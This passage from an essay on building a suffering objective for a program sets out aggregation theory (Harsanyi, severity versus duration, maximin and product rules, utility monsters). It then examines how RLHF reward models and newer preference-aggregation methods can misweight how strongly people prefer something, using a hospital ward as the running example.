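Sen objected that Harsanyi had proved less than he claimed. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, quote Sen's complaint that the theorem yields "only linearity". Bentham wanted to add up the pleasure and pain people feel, whereas Harsanyi's utilities come from rankings of gambles. The theorem doesn't show that these utilities are proportional to what people feel.

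Suppose s measures how much a patient suffers, and both patients are so cautious about severe pain that −s² represents their rankings of gambles. With equal weights, W is largest when the sum of s² is smallest. Reducing a patient's suffering from 8 to 5 lowers that sum by 39 (64 − 25), while reducing it from 5 to 3 lowers the sum by 16 (25 − 9), although the reductions in suffering are 3 and 2. All three premises can therefore hold while the program minimises something other than total suffering.

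The economist John Weymark developed the objection to Harsanyi's conclusion. Expected utilities are a convenient way to represent a ranking, but other numbers represent the same ranking, and with those numbers the overall formula may not be a sum. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, traces the criticism to the claim that expected utility theory is ordinal, while Harsanyi's conclusion needs cardinal utility.

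Fleurbaey and Mongin offer a formal reply. They start with an observer who already ranks certain outcomes by adding up welfare in Bentham's sense. They then assume that this observer's ranking can be extended to gambles without breaking any of Harsanyi's premises. This leads to an equation of the form

f(z₁ + … + zₙ) = f₁(z₁) + … + fₙ(zₙ)

where zᵢ is person i's welfare and fᵢ turns that welfare into a utility for gambles. Under mild conditions the equation holds only if every fᵢ is a straight line with the same slope. Welfare and expected utility then agree, and anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises must maximise a weighted sum of welfare.

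Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that the weights remain open. The theorem also depends heavily on the assumption about gambles. If Ana's caution makes her utility −s², no such extension exists, and an observer who wants to minimise total suffering has to overrule her about some gambles. That may be right, but the theorem then gives the observer no support.

Greaves defends Harsanyi differently. She suggests that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" did not refer to one exact quantity. People could say which of two lives was better, but the word's meaning did not determine whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. Harsanyi was therefore free to define it precisely using gambles, and she calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". She accepts the separate criticism that he established only a weighted sum. Her defence is more persuasive for well-being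 in general than for pain, because if there are facts about how much more one pain hurts than another, a scale based on gambles can get them wrong.

### Severity and duration

The simplest total multiplies how bad a pain is by how long it lasts. A more general version first transforms the intensity:

S = Σᵢ ∫ f(sᵢ(t)) dt

If f(s) = s, this is the simple total. If f is convex, meaning that it rises increasingly steeply, each extra point of severity counts for more when the pain is already severe. On a threshold view, any time spent above some level of pain is worse than any amount of time below it. The views differ a great deal on how a short severe pain compares with a long mild one.

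| View of intensity | Hours at level 2 that are as bad as one hour at level 8 |
|---|---|
| Linear, f(s) = s | 4 |
| Squared, f(s) = s² | 16 |
| Cubed, f(s) = s³ | 64 |
| Threshold at level 7 | No number is enough |

The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld holds a convex view. He thinks far more than four hours of fairly intense suffering would be better than one hour of suffering four times as intense. Many people would probably agree, and there are two possible reasons. The scale may understate severe pain, so that a pain rated 8 is really more than four times as intense as one rated 2. Or the scale may be accurate, and severe pain may deserve more weight than its intensity alone would give it. Designers who have already corrected the scale should not also square the numbers unless they accept the second reason.

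Squaring the scores hardly matters in the ward example. Ben's scores of 5 and 3 become 5k and 3k on Ana's scale, so the dose is worth 39 if Ana gets it and 16k² if Ben does. The two values are equal when k is about 1.56, compared with 1.5 for the simple sum. Higher powers move this switching point towards 1.6 but never past it. Uncertainty about k is a much bigger problem here than uncertainty about f.

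Squaring, however, makes the zero point matter. When k is 1.5, the dose would lower Ben's pain from 7.5 to 4.5 on Ana's scale, a gain of 36 after squaring, and Ana gets the dose. If his scale also starts one point higher than hers, his pain would fall from 8.5 to 5.5, a gain of 42, and he gets the dose. With a simple sum, the extra point would have cancelled out.

The choice of f has more effect when durations are very unequal. Suppose a farmed chicken lives for 47 days and takes 30 seconds to die at slaughter. Its life lasts about 135,000 times as long as its death, so on the linear view the death contains more suffering only if its average intensity is more than about 135,000 times that of the rest of the bird's life. If intensity is squared and the pain during its life is steady, the death needs to be only about 370 times as intense.

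There is little evidence about how people weigh severity against duration. Experiments that make people choose between a long mild pain and a short severe one are hard to find, and ethics boards would rightly forbid the most informative ones. The closest evidence comes from health economics, where some respondents would accept a severe health state for a limited time but would rather be dead than stay in it longer. One said such a state would be tolerable for a month but not for ten years. This suggests that an additional year can be worse than the one before, perhaps because people find it hard to bear a pain that never ends. If so, the intensity rises over time, and the formula can account for that without a new rule.

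Other results fit the formula less well. Jonker and Norman found in 2022 that most people choosing between health states behaved as if they added severity and duration, and only a minority as if they multiplied them. Adding implies that an extra year makes a state worse by the same amount however severe it is, which is hard to accept as a view about pain. People may have been using a shortcut to answer the survey, but a curve fitted to average answers may still describe few of the people who gave them.

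Memory is also a poor guide to duration. In experiments by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues, people preferred a longer painful episode to a shorter one if the extra part was milder. An episode of 60 seconds at level 8 comes to 480 point-seconds. Adding 30 seconds at level 4 raises the total to 600, but people who judge the episode mainly by its peak and its end will remember it as less bad. Kahneman later distinguished between what people want when they make a decision and the pleasure and pain they experience. A measure of suffering needs to count what people experience, including distressing memories for as long as they last.

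Long-lasting pain can also prevent people from enjoying anything. A measure of suffering leaves out this lost enjoyment unless the person is distressed about it. Two patients whose pain follows the same course therefore get the same score, even if only one of them can still enjoy a meal or a visit.

### Many mild pains and one agony

Adding pain across people implies that enough mild pains outweigh one person's agony, which many find hard to accept. If a million people each have a pain of 0.1 for an hour, the simple total is 100,000 point-hours, 10,000 times the total for one person at level 10 for an hour. A convex f raises the number of mild pains needed, but some finite number is always enough.

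One argument for this conclusion doesn't assume any formula. Two people spending an hour in pain at level 9.9 seems worse than one person spending an hour at level 10, and four people spending an hour at 9.8 seems worse again. After 99 steps, about 6 × 10²⁹ people spend an hour at 0.1. If each step makes things worse, and if being worse carries over from one step to the next, this is worse than the one person's hour at level 10.

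A common objection to adding up pain across people is that nobody experiences the total. Suppose five minor toothaches at once would feel as bad to one person as a single major toothache. If five people have one minor toothache each, none of them feels anything that bad. Objectors argue that since pain matters because of how it feels, the five people's toothaches together cannot be as bad as one person's major toothache.

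The premise about experience is true, but adding pains together doesn't imply that anybody feels the total. Five small oranges can weigh more than one large orange even though none of the five is heavy. Likewise, five minor toothaches are five bad things, each bad for somebody. We also add pain across time, though Ana never feels three hours of pain at once. The objector can answer that Ana at least lives through all three hours. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that a second person's pain adds nothing.

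Refusing to add across people also has difficulties. Most objectors accept that agony for both Ana and Ben is worse than agony for Ana alone. If Carl's agony would be just as bad as Ana's, it seems to follow that agony for both Ana and Ben is worse than agony for Carl alone. To avoid this conclusion, objectors must deny that one consistent ranking covers all these cases. Some do, and would hold a lottery in which each person's chance of rescue depends on how much they stand to suffer. This may be a respectful way to choose between people, but it doesn't produce a total that a program could minimise.

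A threshold blocks the argument at one step. The writers Magnus Vinding and Jonathan Leighton both hold that some suffering is so extreme that no amount of mild suffering can be as bad. In Leighton's example, one person being tortured is incomparably worse than a million people having mild hangovers. The comparison is persuasive because it leaves out all the levels of suffering between a mild hangover and torture.

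Pains seem to form a nearly continuous series, and a strict threshold has to fall somewhere in it. If it falls at 7, one person at 7.01 for a minute counts as worse than ten million people at 6.99 for a year. People could hardly tell the two pains apart, and no existing scale could do so reliably. The philosopher R. G. Collingwood observed that as a hand moves towards a fire, the feeling changes in kind as well as in degree, from warmth to heat to torment. These may be different kinds of feeling, but they shade into one another, so they don't explain why so much should depend on a difference of 0.02.

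The problem gets worse when outcomes are uncertain. If agony outranks everything milder, so does a one-in-a-billion risk of agony, and a program would use all its resources to reduce such risks before it treated a single headache. This ranking violates one of the axioms behind Harsanyi's theorem, that a small enough risk of a terrible outcome is worth taking for some gain. The philosopher Michael Huemer makes a similar point about the view that one death is worse than any number of mild headaches. That view seems to require much lower speed limits, since they would save lives and cause only inconvenience, but few people want them.

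A steep curve would keep most of the threshold's appeal. If each extra point made a pain ten times as bad, an hour at level 10 would be as bad as 100 million hours at level 2, or about 11,400 years. A pain of 7.01 would be only about 5 per cent worse than one of 6.99. Some people will still feel that 11,400 years of mild pain is better than an hour of agony. That feeling is weak evidence, because they can imagine a moment of agony fairly well but cannot imagine 11,400 years of anything.

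### Four rules on one case

People's scores can be combined in ways other than adding them up. Suppose the ward has three pain-control plans that cost the same, and both patients' scores are on one scale. In the last column of the table, each patient's welfare is 10 minus their pain score.

| Plan | Ana's pain | Ben's pain | Sum | Sum of squares | Worst pain | Product of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
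| P | 1 | 8 | 9 | 65 | 8 | 9 × 2 = 18 |
| Q | 3 | 7 | 10 | 58 | 7 | 7 × 3 = 21 |
| R | 6 | 6 | 12 | 72 | 6 | 4 × 4 = 16 |

P leaves the least pain in total, so it ranks first under the sum. Q ranks first under the sum of squares, which is one way to give priority to the worse off. Q also ranks first under Nash's product rule, which *Quantifying Inefficiency* credits to a 1979 paper by Kaneko and Nakamura. R ranks first under maximin, Rawls's rule of judging a society by its worst-off members.

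Squaring pain intensity at each moment and squaring each person's total pain can give different rankings when durations differ. Suppose Ana spends ten hours at level 2 and Ben spends two hours at level 8. Squaring the intensity at each moment gives Ana 40 (4 × 10) and Ben 128 (64 × 2), so Ben's pain counts for more. To give priority to the person with more suffering altogether, we first multiply intensity by hours, which gives 20 for Ana and 16 for Ben, and then square those totals. Ana's pain now counts for more, at 400 to Ben's 256. Designers who want to favour "the worst off" need to decide whether they mean the moments of most intense pain or the people who suffer most in total.

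The rules also require different information. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, test this by changing the numbers and checking whether a rule's ranking stays the same, much as Stevens did for a single scale.

The plans show why, as Harsanyi pointed out, using the sum requires comparing differences in score between people, while using maximin requires comparing levels. Adding 2 to all of Ana's scores and 5 to all of Ben's raises every total by 7, so the ranking by sum stays the same, but doubling only Ben's scores makes P and Q tie. Under maximin, R is still the best plan if everybody's scores are squared, but adding 3 to Ana's scores alone makes Q the best.

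The sum of squares requires a common unit and a true zero. If we add 4 to every score, its result changes from Q to P. Another formula for priority, the sum of e^(γs) for some positive γ, gives the same result after this addition but depends on the size of the unit. With γ at 0.5, the result is Q, but it changes to R if the nurses rate the same pains out of 20 instead of 10.

Blackorby and Bossert use such tests to narrow down the choice of rule. Adding up the scores is the only rule for three or more people that treats them all alike, responds to every improvement, avoids sudden jumps, ignores people whom a choice doesn't affect, and uses only comparable levels and differences. Unlike Harsanyi's theorem, this result gives everyone equal weight, but only because it assumes that the scores are comparable.

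If we drop the ban on sudden jumps, require a small concern for equality, and use only comparisons of levels, the only remaining rule is leximin, which is maximin with ties broken by the next-worst-off person. The argument for the sum is weaker for pain than for welfare in general, because having no pain seems to be a natural zero. If it is, we have enough information to apply the squared rule, and excluding that rule requires a moral reason.

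Maximin also has a problem with the number of people affected. Like leximin, it requires lowering one person's pain from 6 to 5.9 even if that raises the pain of a million others from 1 to 5.8.

The product rule needs no exchange rate, because multiplying Ben's welfare by any positive constant k multiplies every product by k. On the ward, the dose would raise Ana's welfare from 2 to 5 or Ben's from 5 to 7. Treating Ana gives 5 × 5 = 25 and treating Ben gives 2 × 7 = 14, so Ana gets the dose whatever k is.

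But the rule depends on where each person's welfare starts. If we instead measure welfare from the worst pain in each patient's records, 9 for Ana and 5 for Ben, it is 1 for Ana and 0 for Ben before the dose. Treating Ana gives 4 × 0 = 0 and treating Ben gives 1 × 2 = 2, so Ben gets the dose. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, argues that rules which seem to avoid comparing people often bring in such comparisons by considering further options, and a baseline is one way of doing that. The product also stays at zero while anyone is at the baseline, however much everyone else suffers.

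### Utility monsters and super-beneficiaries

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued against adding up utility by imagining a "utility monster" that gains far more from any sacrifice than other people lose. Maximising the sum then seems to require that everyone be "sacrificed in the monster's maw". In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) think that something like this could become possible. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a super-beneficiary. They use a separate term, super-patient, for a being with higher moral status than a human.

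Shulman and Bostrom consider conscious computer minds, which they assume suitable designs could produce. Such minds might be quick to copy, need little energy to run, or be capable of pleasures beyond any human's. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, a simple total would be higher if the energy went to the digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that simple utilitarianism would require giving such beings everything, and letting humanity die out once it was no longer useful to them. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that large numbers of beings have the same effect, so the problem arises even if no single life is millions of times better than ours.

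Shulman and Bostrom argue that time should be measured as the mind experiences it. If a mind ran a thousand times faster than a human brain, one hour of clock time at level 3 would contain 3,000 point-hours of suffering, but a program that integrated over clock time would record only 3 point-hours.

The counterpart for suffering is a patient who feels far more pain than anybody else. Suppose Dora joins Ana and Ben on the ward, and one of her points equals a thousand of Ana's. The dose would lower Dora's rating only from 0.10 to 0.09, but that is equivalent to 10 of Ana's points, while the same dose would lower Ana's rating by only 3. Minimizing the sum therefore means giving the dose to Dora. This is less troubling than Nozick's case, because if Dora really is in that much pain, she needs help more than the others do, and a measure of suffering should reflect that.

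Priority to the worse off gives some protection against monsters of pleasure, because extra benefits count for less when they go to someone who already has a great deal. But it strengthens Dora's claim. Her pain falls from 100 to 90 on Ana's scale, a reduction of 1,900 after squaring, compared with 39 for Ana. Her claim was about three times as strong as Ana's under the sum, and squaring makes it nearly fifty times as strong. Maximin would give her absolute priority.

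Rescaling rules would prevent either kind of monster by giving everyone equal weight. Shulman and Bostrom object that such rules may give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind. They prefer a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99 per cent of resources and humans receive 0.01 per cent. Measured by total wellbeing, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. They estimate that it could also be more than 90 per cent as good for humans as keeping everything, provided the digital minds had made the world vastly richer. The compromise works because people gain less and less from each further share of an enormous fortune, so it doesn't help when there is no surplus to divide, as when a hospital ward has one dose left.

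## Learning a welfare objective from people's choices

Developers of AI chatbots rarely ask people for numerical scores. Instead, they show someone two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use many of these choices to fit a score that predicts which answers people will prefer, then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A hospital could build an objective the same way by asking patients to compare pairs of night routines or treatments.

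### Fitting scores to comparisons

The program that assigns the scores is a reward model. Most developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between two options' scores into the probability that someone chooses the first:

P(y chosen over z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here r(y) and r(z) are the scores of options y and z. If the scores are equal, the probability that a person chooses y is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if y scores 1 point higher than z, 88 per cent if it scores 2 points higher and 98 per cent if it scores 4 points higher. Researchers calculate disability weights in much the same way, using a slightly different curve to convert how much people disagree about two health conditions into a distance between them.

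To fit the scores, developers minimise a total penalty, with one term for each comparison:

L = Σ log(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

The penalty is small when the chosen option already scores much higher than the rejected one. Each training step raises the chosen option's score and lowers the rejected option's, and the change is larger when the model gave that choice a low probability. If 75 out of 100 people choose y over z, and there are no other options, the gap between the two scores settles at about 1.1, because σ(1.1) is about 0.75. In a chatbot, a neural network calculates r from the text, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

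The formula assumes that everyone shares the same underlying scores and that their answers differ only because their judgements are noisy. This is reasonable when people are checking arithmetic, but much less so when patients choose different routines because they have different illnesses.

### Ranking by average win rate

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what happens when people's preferences really differ. If each option can have any score and there are enough comparisons, the fitted scores rank the options by their Borda score. An option's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

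At the best fit, no small change to any one score reduces the penalty. This is true exactly when each option's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. Options with higher fitted scores have higher predicted win rates, so ranking options by fitted score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

Suppose 60 per cent of patients rank three night routines X, Y, Z, the other 40 per cent rank them Y, Z, X, and everyone answers without mistakes. X has a Borda score of 0.60, because 60 per cent of patients prefer it to either alternative. Y has 0.70 (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1), because the larger group prefers it to one of the alternatives and the smaller group prefers it to both. Z has 0.20. The fitted score of Y is about 0.3 above that of X, so the model predicts that 42 per cent of patients would choose X over Y, but 60 per cent do.

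Whether Y is the best routine depends on how much each one helps, which the rankings don't show.

| Points of relief | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: larger group | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Case 1: smaller group | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Case 1: average | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Case 2: larger group | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Case 2: smaller group | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Case 2: average | 1.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |

The patients give the same answers in both cases, so the reward model ranks Y first each time. That ranking is right in the second case, but in the first, X relieves three times as much pain as Y. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda scores favour options that most people find acceptable over options that some people strongly support and others strongly oppose. On a ward, this could protect a minority from a painful routine or deprive a majority of a very effective one, and the reward model can't distinguish the two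 outcomes.

Borda scores also depend on which options people compare. If the hospital tests four slightly different versions of Y, and patients choose between those versions at random, each version scores 0.58 and X moves into first place, even though patients' preferences between X and Y haven't changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to options with many close neighbours, but someone still has to decide how similar options must be to count as close. Some developers replace people's answers with the majority's choice before they fit the model. This ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win, which would put X first instead of Y on the original list.

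Another problem is that real reward models can't set each option's score independently. Treatments with features in common share some of the numbers that determine their scores, so fitting one comparison better can mean fitting another worse. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a model whose score is a weighted sum of features can rank z above y even when everyone prefers y, though such cases may be rare.

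### Two populations with the same answers

Collecting more comparisons of this kind will not recover the missing information about strength. Suppose now that each patient follows the Bradley–Terry formula with personal utilities, so that a patient who favours y by 4 units chooses it 98 per cent of the time. If 40 per cent of patients favour y over z by 4 units, and 60 per cent favour z by 1.525, the share of answers that favour y is

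0.4 × σ(4) + 0.6 × σ(−1.525) = 0.4 × 0.982 + 0.6 × 0.179 = 0.50

But the average advantage of y is 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1.525, or 0.685 units. At least two other populations would give the same data.

| Population | Share of answers for y | Average advantage of y |
|---|---|---|
| 40% favour y by 4, 60% favour z by 1.525 | 50% | 0.685 |
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 0 |
| 40% favour z by 4, 60% favour y by 1.525 | 50% | −0.685 |

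A reward model fitted to these answers gives y and z equal scores in all three cases. The equal scores leave out a real gain from choosing y in the first case and a real loss from choosing it in the third.

This happens because the curve flattens as preferences get stronger. If the 40 per cent in the first population favoured y by 8 units instead of 4, the average advantage of y would more than triple, to 2.285. Its share of the answers would rise only from 50 to 50.7 per cent, because these patients already choose y almost every time. Halpern and colleagues point out that the share of answers would identify the option with more total welfare only if the curve were a straight line.

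### How much welfare can be lost

Economists and computer scientists measure this kind of loss by a rule's distortion, which is the highest possible average utility divided by the average utility the rule achieves, in the worst case that fits the data. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 4 means people might get only a quarter of the average utility that was possible.

The definition puts everybody's utilities between 0 and 1 and uses a number η (eta) for how sharply choices respond to them. Someone chooses y over z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))). Let η be 4. Suppose 40 per cent of patients get 1 from y and 0 from z, while 60 per cent get 0 from y and 0.381 from z. These are the first population's preferences on the new scale, so the answers split evenly again. The average utility is 0.40 from y and 0.23 from z. A rule that picks z therefore achieves 0.23 when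 0.40 was available, a ratio of 1.75. A rule that picks y does equally badly if the utilities of y and z are swapped, which would produce the same even split. Tossing a coin achieves 0.31 on average in both cases, a ratio of 1.27. This is less welfare than a rule achieves when it picks the better option, but more than it achieves when it picks the worse one.

Halpern and colleagues report that, with three or more options, always choosing the option with the top Bradley–Terry score has a worst-case distortion that grows at least as fast as η and no faster than η². Any rule that uses only one comparison from each person has a distortion of at least about η/2 when η is large. If that approximation held at an η of 20, even the best such rule could leave people with a tenth of the achievable welfare.

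The bounds get worse as people choose more consistently (higher η), because someone who slightly prefers y then chooses it almost as reliably as someone who desperately needs it. Occasional mistakes help show how strong a preference is, since people make fewer of them when more is at stake.

Nash learning from human feedback does reach the lower limit of η/2. Instead of fitting scores, it looks for a mixture of options that no other mixture would beat in more than half of the comparisons. If three patients' rankings form a cycle, as with the night routines A, B and C earlier, it uses each routine on a third of the nights. This is better than choosing an arbitrary winner, but the guarantee assumes that the exchange rate between people is known, because it compares the best and worst cases on a scale from 0 to 1 that everyone already shares.

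### Asking for a little more

The hospital can easily recover some of the lost information. If it asks each patient the same question twice and keeps each patient's answers together, it can tell whether the patients are divided or indifferent. If everyone is indifferent, half the patients will give the same answer both times. In the first population in the table, 81 per cent will, because most of them have a clear preference.

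However, repeating the question once doesn't show which side has the stronger preference, because the first and third populations still produce identical results. Finding that out requires different questions or further assumptions. Halpern and colleagues describe work that assumes everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same known features. Under some further conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population. Once researchers know that distribution, they can maximise the sum of utilities, protect the worst off, or use any other rule.

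Other researchers ask people to pick the best of three options. Each answer shows how one person's favourite compares with two alternatives, which two comparisons from different people do not show. Halpern and colleagues report that these answers are enough to recover essentially everything, again with assumptions about the structure of preferences.

Response times can also help, since people may answer faster when they feel more strongly. A patient who instantly chooses the stronger painkiller probably wants it more than if she had hesitated. But a patient who reads slowly, or who is drowsy from the last dose, would look less bothered than he is. Response times are most convincing for comparing one person's answers with each other. Using them to compare Ana with Ben requires assuming that both think at the same speed.

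### Where the exchange rate comes from

Even the methods that recover everything express it in a particular unit. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 1 between two options means that a person chooses the better one 73 per cent of the time. It therefore uses the noise in people's answers as the common unit, much as Edgeworth used the smallest difference a person can notice. Suppose the dose would relieve Ana and Ben equally, but Ana is alert and chooses it over nothing 95 per cent of the time, while Ben is tired and does so 73 per cent of the time. The fitted gap is 2.9 for Ana and 1 for Ben, so a program that adds them up will treat her relief as nearly three times as large as his.

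Other methods ignore the noise and fix the unit by convention. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare possible results of the US system for allocating donor hearts. Each result consisted of six figures: the years of life gained per donor heart, the share of waiting patients who survive a year, the share who get a transplant within a year, the transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups, and the distance hearts travel. An algorithm chose each question to narrow down how much weight the respondent gave to each figure. The 26 people who finished, all from academic communities, answered about 40 questions each.

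The method represents each person's utility as a weighted sum:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w₆x₆

As with utilities derived from gambles, people's answers don't determine the size of their units, so Zilberstein and colleagues rescale each person's weights before averaging them across people. In some parts of the method each person's weights add up to 1, and in others the squares of the weights add up to 1. Like the range and variance rules, both conventions remove any difference in how much people care overall.

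The two conventions are interchangeable for one person, but they can give different averages across people. Suppose the only two figures are life years and fairness. The first respondent cares only about life years, and the second cares equally about both.

| | Weights add up to 1 | Vector has length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First respondent | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Second respondent | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.71, 0.71) |
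| Average | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.85, 0.35) |

Suppose one policy improves life years by 1 unit and another improves fairness by 2.7 units. Under the first convention, the life-years policy wins by 0.75 to 0.68. Under the second, the fairness policy wins by 0.95 to 0.85. The second convention gives every vector a length of 1, which favours people who care about several things because their weights add up to more. Zilberstein and colleagues note that averaging maximises welfare, but this is true only if the convention already gives each person the right weight.

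On average, respondents gave a weight of 0.37 to life years, 0.28 to survival on the waiting list and only 0.04 to distance. The fitted weights correctly predicted 76 per cent of each person's answers to ten further questions, or 80 per cent excluding answers of "too close to call". Language models that were also given people's written explanations did no better. The researchers used the average weights to design an allocation policy and tested it in a simulation based on 2019 records. It achieved 95 per cent of the score possible with perfect knowledge of the future, compared with 66 per cent for the existing policy.

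The convention hardly matters to that comparison, because the new policy did at least slightly better on every measure except distance. It matters more when the new policy is compared with a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient with the most years to gain. That rule gained slightly more life years per heart (10.21 against 10.10) but gave transplants to fewer patients from disadvantaged communities (60.8 per cent against 66.2), so the choice between the two depends on how much each person's priorities count.

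### Estimating the average from anonymous answers

Many companies don't record which answers came from the same person, and would rather change a formula than rebuild their data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) offer them a method in *The Sign Estimator*. They first show that when people disagree and the differences between options follow a normal distribution, the usual method recovers a weighted average of their preferences, with more weight on people whose answers are less predictable. People with strong preferences therefore get less weight, because an answer that is equally likely to go either way has a variance of 0.25, while one that goes the same way 98 per cent of the time has a variance of about 0.02.

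Under Aouad and colleagues' formula, a person's weight falls as their preference gets stronger, but the product of weight and strength levels off instead of falling to zero. So they seem to go too far when they add that people with extremely strong preferences are ignored altogether. Pooling everyone's answers has roughly the effect of giving each strong preference the same length, as the heart study does on purpose.

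The Sign Estimator replaces the usual fitting penalty, which keeps falling as a model becomes more confident in a correct prediction, with one that depends mainly on whether the model predicted the right choice. The fitted scores therefore agree with people's answers as often as possible. This recovers the ranking by average utility if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that people are as likely to be a given distance above the average as below it, because the option with the higher average utility is then also the one that most answers favour.

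Aouad and colleagues tested the Sign Estimator on 200 simulated people. Each was simulated by the language model GPT-4o-mini, given a summary of a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. The simulated people judged 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers. The researchers fitted a preference vector to each simulated person and treated the average of these vectors as the truth. The usual method's estimate pointed 63 degrees away from the true average, and the Sign Estimator's pointed 41 degrees away. The share of pairs on which the estimate and the true average disagreed fell from 11.6 to 8.2 per cent. The Sign Estimator also did better than a method that sorts people into groups and fits a separate model to each group.

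That is a real improvement, especially as the researchers did not force the simulated preferences to be symmetric. But the test shows only that the method can recover an average built from a language model's answers, not the welfare of real people. The method also assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy, so it does not solve the problem of the tired patient.

Symmetry is a strong assumption for pain, because many treatments help most people a little and harm a few badly. Aouad and colleagues give an example in which 70 per cent of people gain 1 unit from an option and the other 30 per cent lose a large amount. If the loss is 10 units, the option lowers average utility by 2.3, but 51 per cent of answers still favour it, and the usual method recommends it. The Sign Estimator would too, because it follows the majority and the example isn't symmetric.

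### Setting people's weights openly

If developers do know who gave which answer, they can decide how much each person counts instead of leaving it to a curve. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, fit a separate preference vector, θₙ, to each person n. They summarise a program's behaviour in another vector, its impact ψ, which records how strongly its choices favour each feature of the options compared with choosing at random. Person n's welfare is then

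Uₙ = θₙ · ψ

To calculate person n's score, Uₙ, the designer multiplies how much the person cares about each feature by how strongly the program favours it, then adds up the results. The designer sets a weight wₙ for each person and looks for the achievable impact with the highest Σ wₙUₙ. Because the sum is linear, the designer can easily add a limit on harm, such as Uₙ ≥ b for everybody.

Suppose a program decides each night whether the ward's lights go out at nine or at ten. Ana prefers nine by 4 units, while Ben and Carl each prefer ten by 1. With equal weights, the program always chooses nine. Compared with tossing a coin, Ana gains an average of 2 units a night, and Ben and Carl each lose 0.5. If nobody may lose more than 0.25 on average, the program chooses nine on three nights out of four, and Ana gains 1 unit instead of 2. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that such a limit always has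 the same effect as giving extra weight to the people it protects. Here it doubles the weights of Ben and Carl.

They also prove that when people compare the same kinds of options that the program will later face, ordinary RLHF has the same average impact as picking a person at random for each decision and following that person's answer. On the ward, Ana would choose nine o'clock 98 per cent of the time and the other two would each choose it 27 per cent of the time, so the lights would go out at nine on about 51 per cent of nights, which barely reflects the strength of Ana's preference. An advantage of picking people at random is that nobody can gain by exaggerating when people's answers are fully consistent. But Wojtowicz and colleagues show that it can lose almost all of the available welfare when a few people care intensely and everyone else mildly prefers the opposite.

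Tests of the approach used real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems (whom a vehicle should hit if it can't avoid everyone) and chatbot answers. In the chatbot data, from 2,387 people, some people were worse off than under random choices whether the program maximised total welfare, used ordinary RLHF or picked people at random. Floors removed these losses but lowered average welfare, and that reduction came from protecting a small number of people. In the kidney and food data, people differed more in how strongly they held their views than in which side they took, so picking people at random caused only a limited loss.

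This approach suits a suffering objective better than the Sign Estimator does, because anyone can read the weights and argue about them, although the method doesn't determine what the weights should be. Setting every wₙ to the same value still adds up preferences whose units depend on the noise in each person's answers, so a designer who wants to treat relief equally may need to set unequal weights. The method also needs enough answers from each person to fit that person's preferences, and its harm floors protect people only from harms that the chosen features record.

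### What people want for others

In the kidney data, Wojtowicz and colleagues calculate the "welfare" of the participants who said which patient should get a kidney, not of the patients. If a participant thinks younger patients should come first, their Uₙ rises whenever a younger patient gets the organ. The formula doesn't account for whether the transplant reduces anyone's suffering. The heart study has a similar gap, since its 26 respondents judged results for patients, and none of the six figures they judged measures pain or distress.

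These studies asked the right people for their purpose, which was to learn what people think an allocation system should do. A suffering objective instead needs information about how much each person suffers. Suppose a hundred visitors to the ward compare Ana and Ben, and ninety choose Ana for the last dose because Ben has been rude to the nurses. A reward model could learn this preference perfectly, and a program that maximised the learned reward would give Ana the dose even if Ben was in more pain. If some visitors were upset to see Ben get the dose, the total should include their distress, measured in the same units as his pain, rather than their votes.

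Asking only patients doesn't fully separate the two. Ben might choose to give the dose to Ana because he is kind, and a program that treated his choice as evidence of his own pain would infer that he didn't need it. It is safer to ask each patient about their own experience, such as which of the last two nights hurt more. Ben's answers show how his nights compare with each other, but k still has to come from another source.

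People's choices about others can help decide how an hour of agony compares with a week of mild pain, or how much priority the worst off should get. These are partly moral questions, and the public can reasonably expect a say in them. A hospital could use patients' reports and physiology to estimate how much each person suffers, and use the public's choices only to decide how the program should weigh those estimates. If it trained the program on choices alone, a newborn's pain would count only as far as the people making the choices cared about it.

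## What an optimiser does with a suffering score

A hospital could track average pain ratings for years without much trouble, then get bad results as soon as it told a program to lower them. The action with the lowest score may relieve a lot of pain, or the score may understate the pain that remains.

### How selection finds the errors

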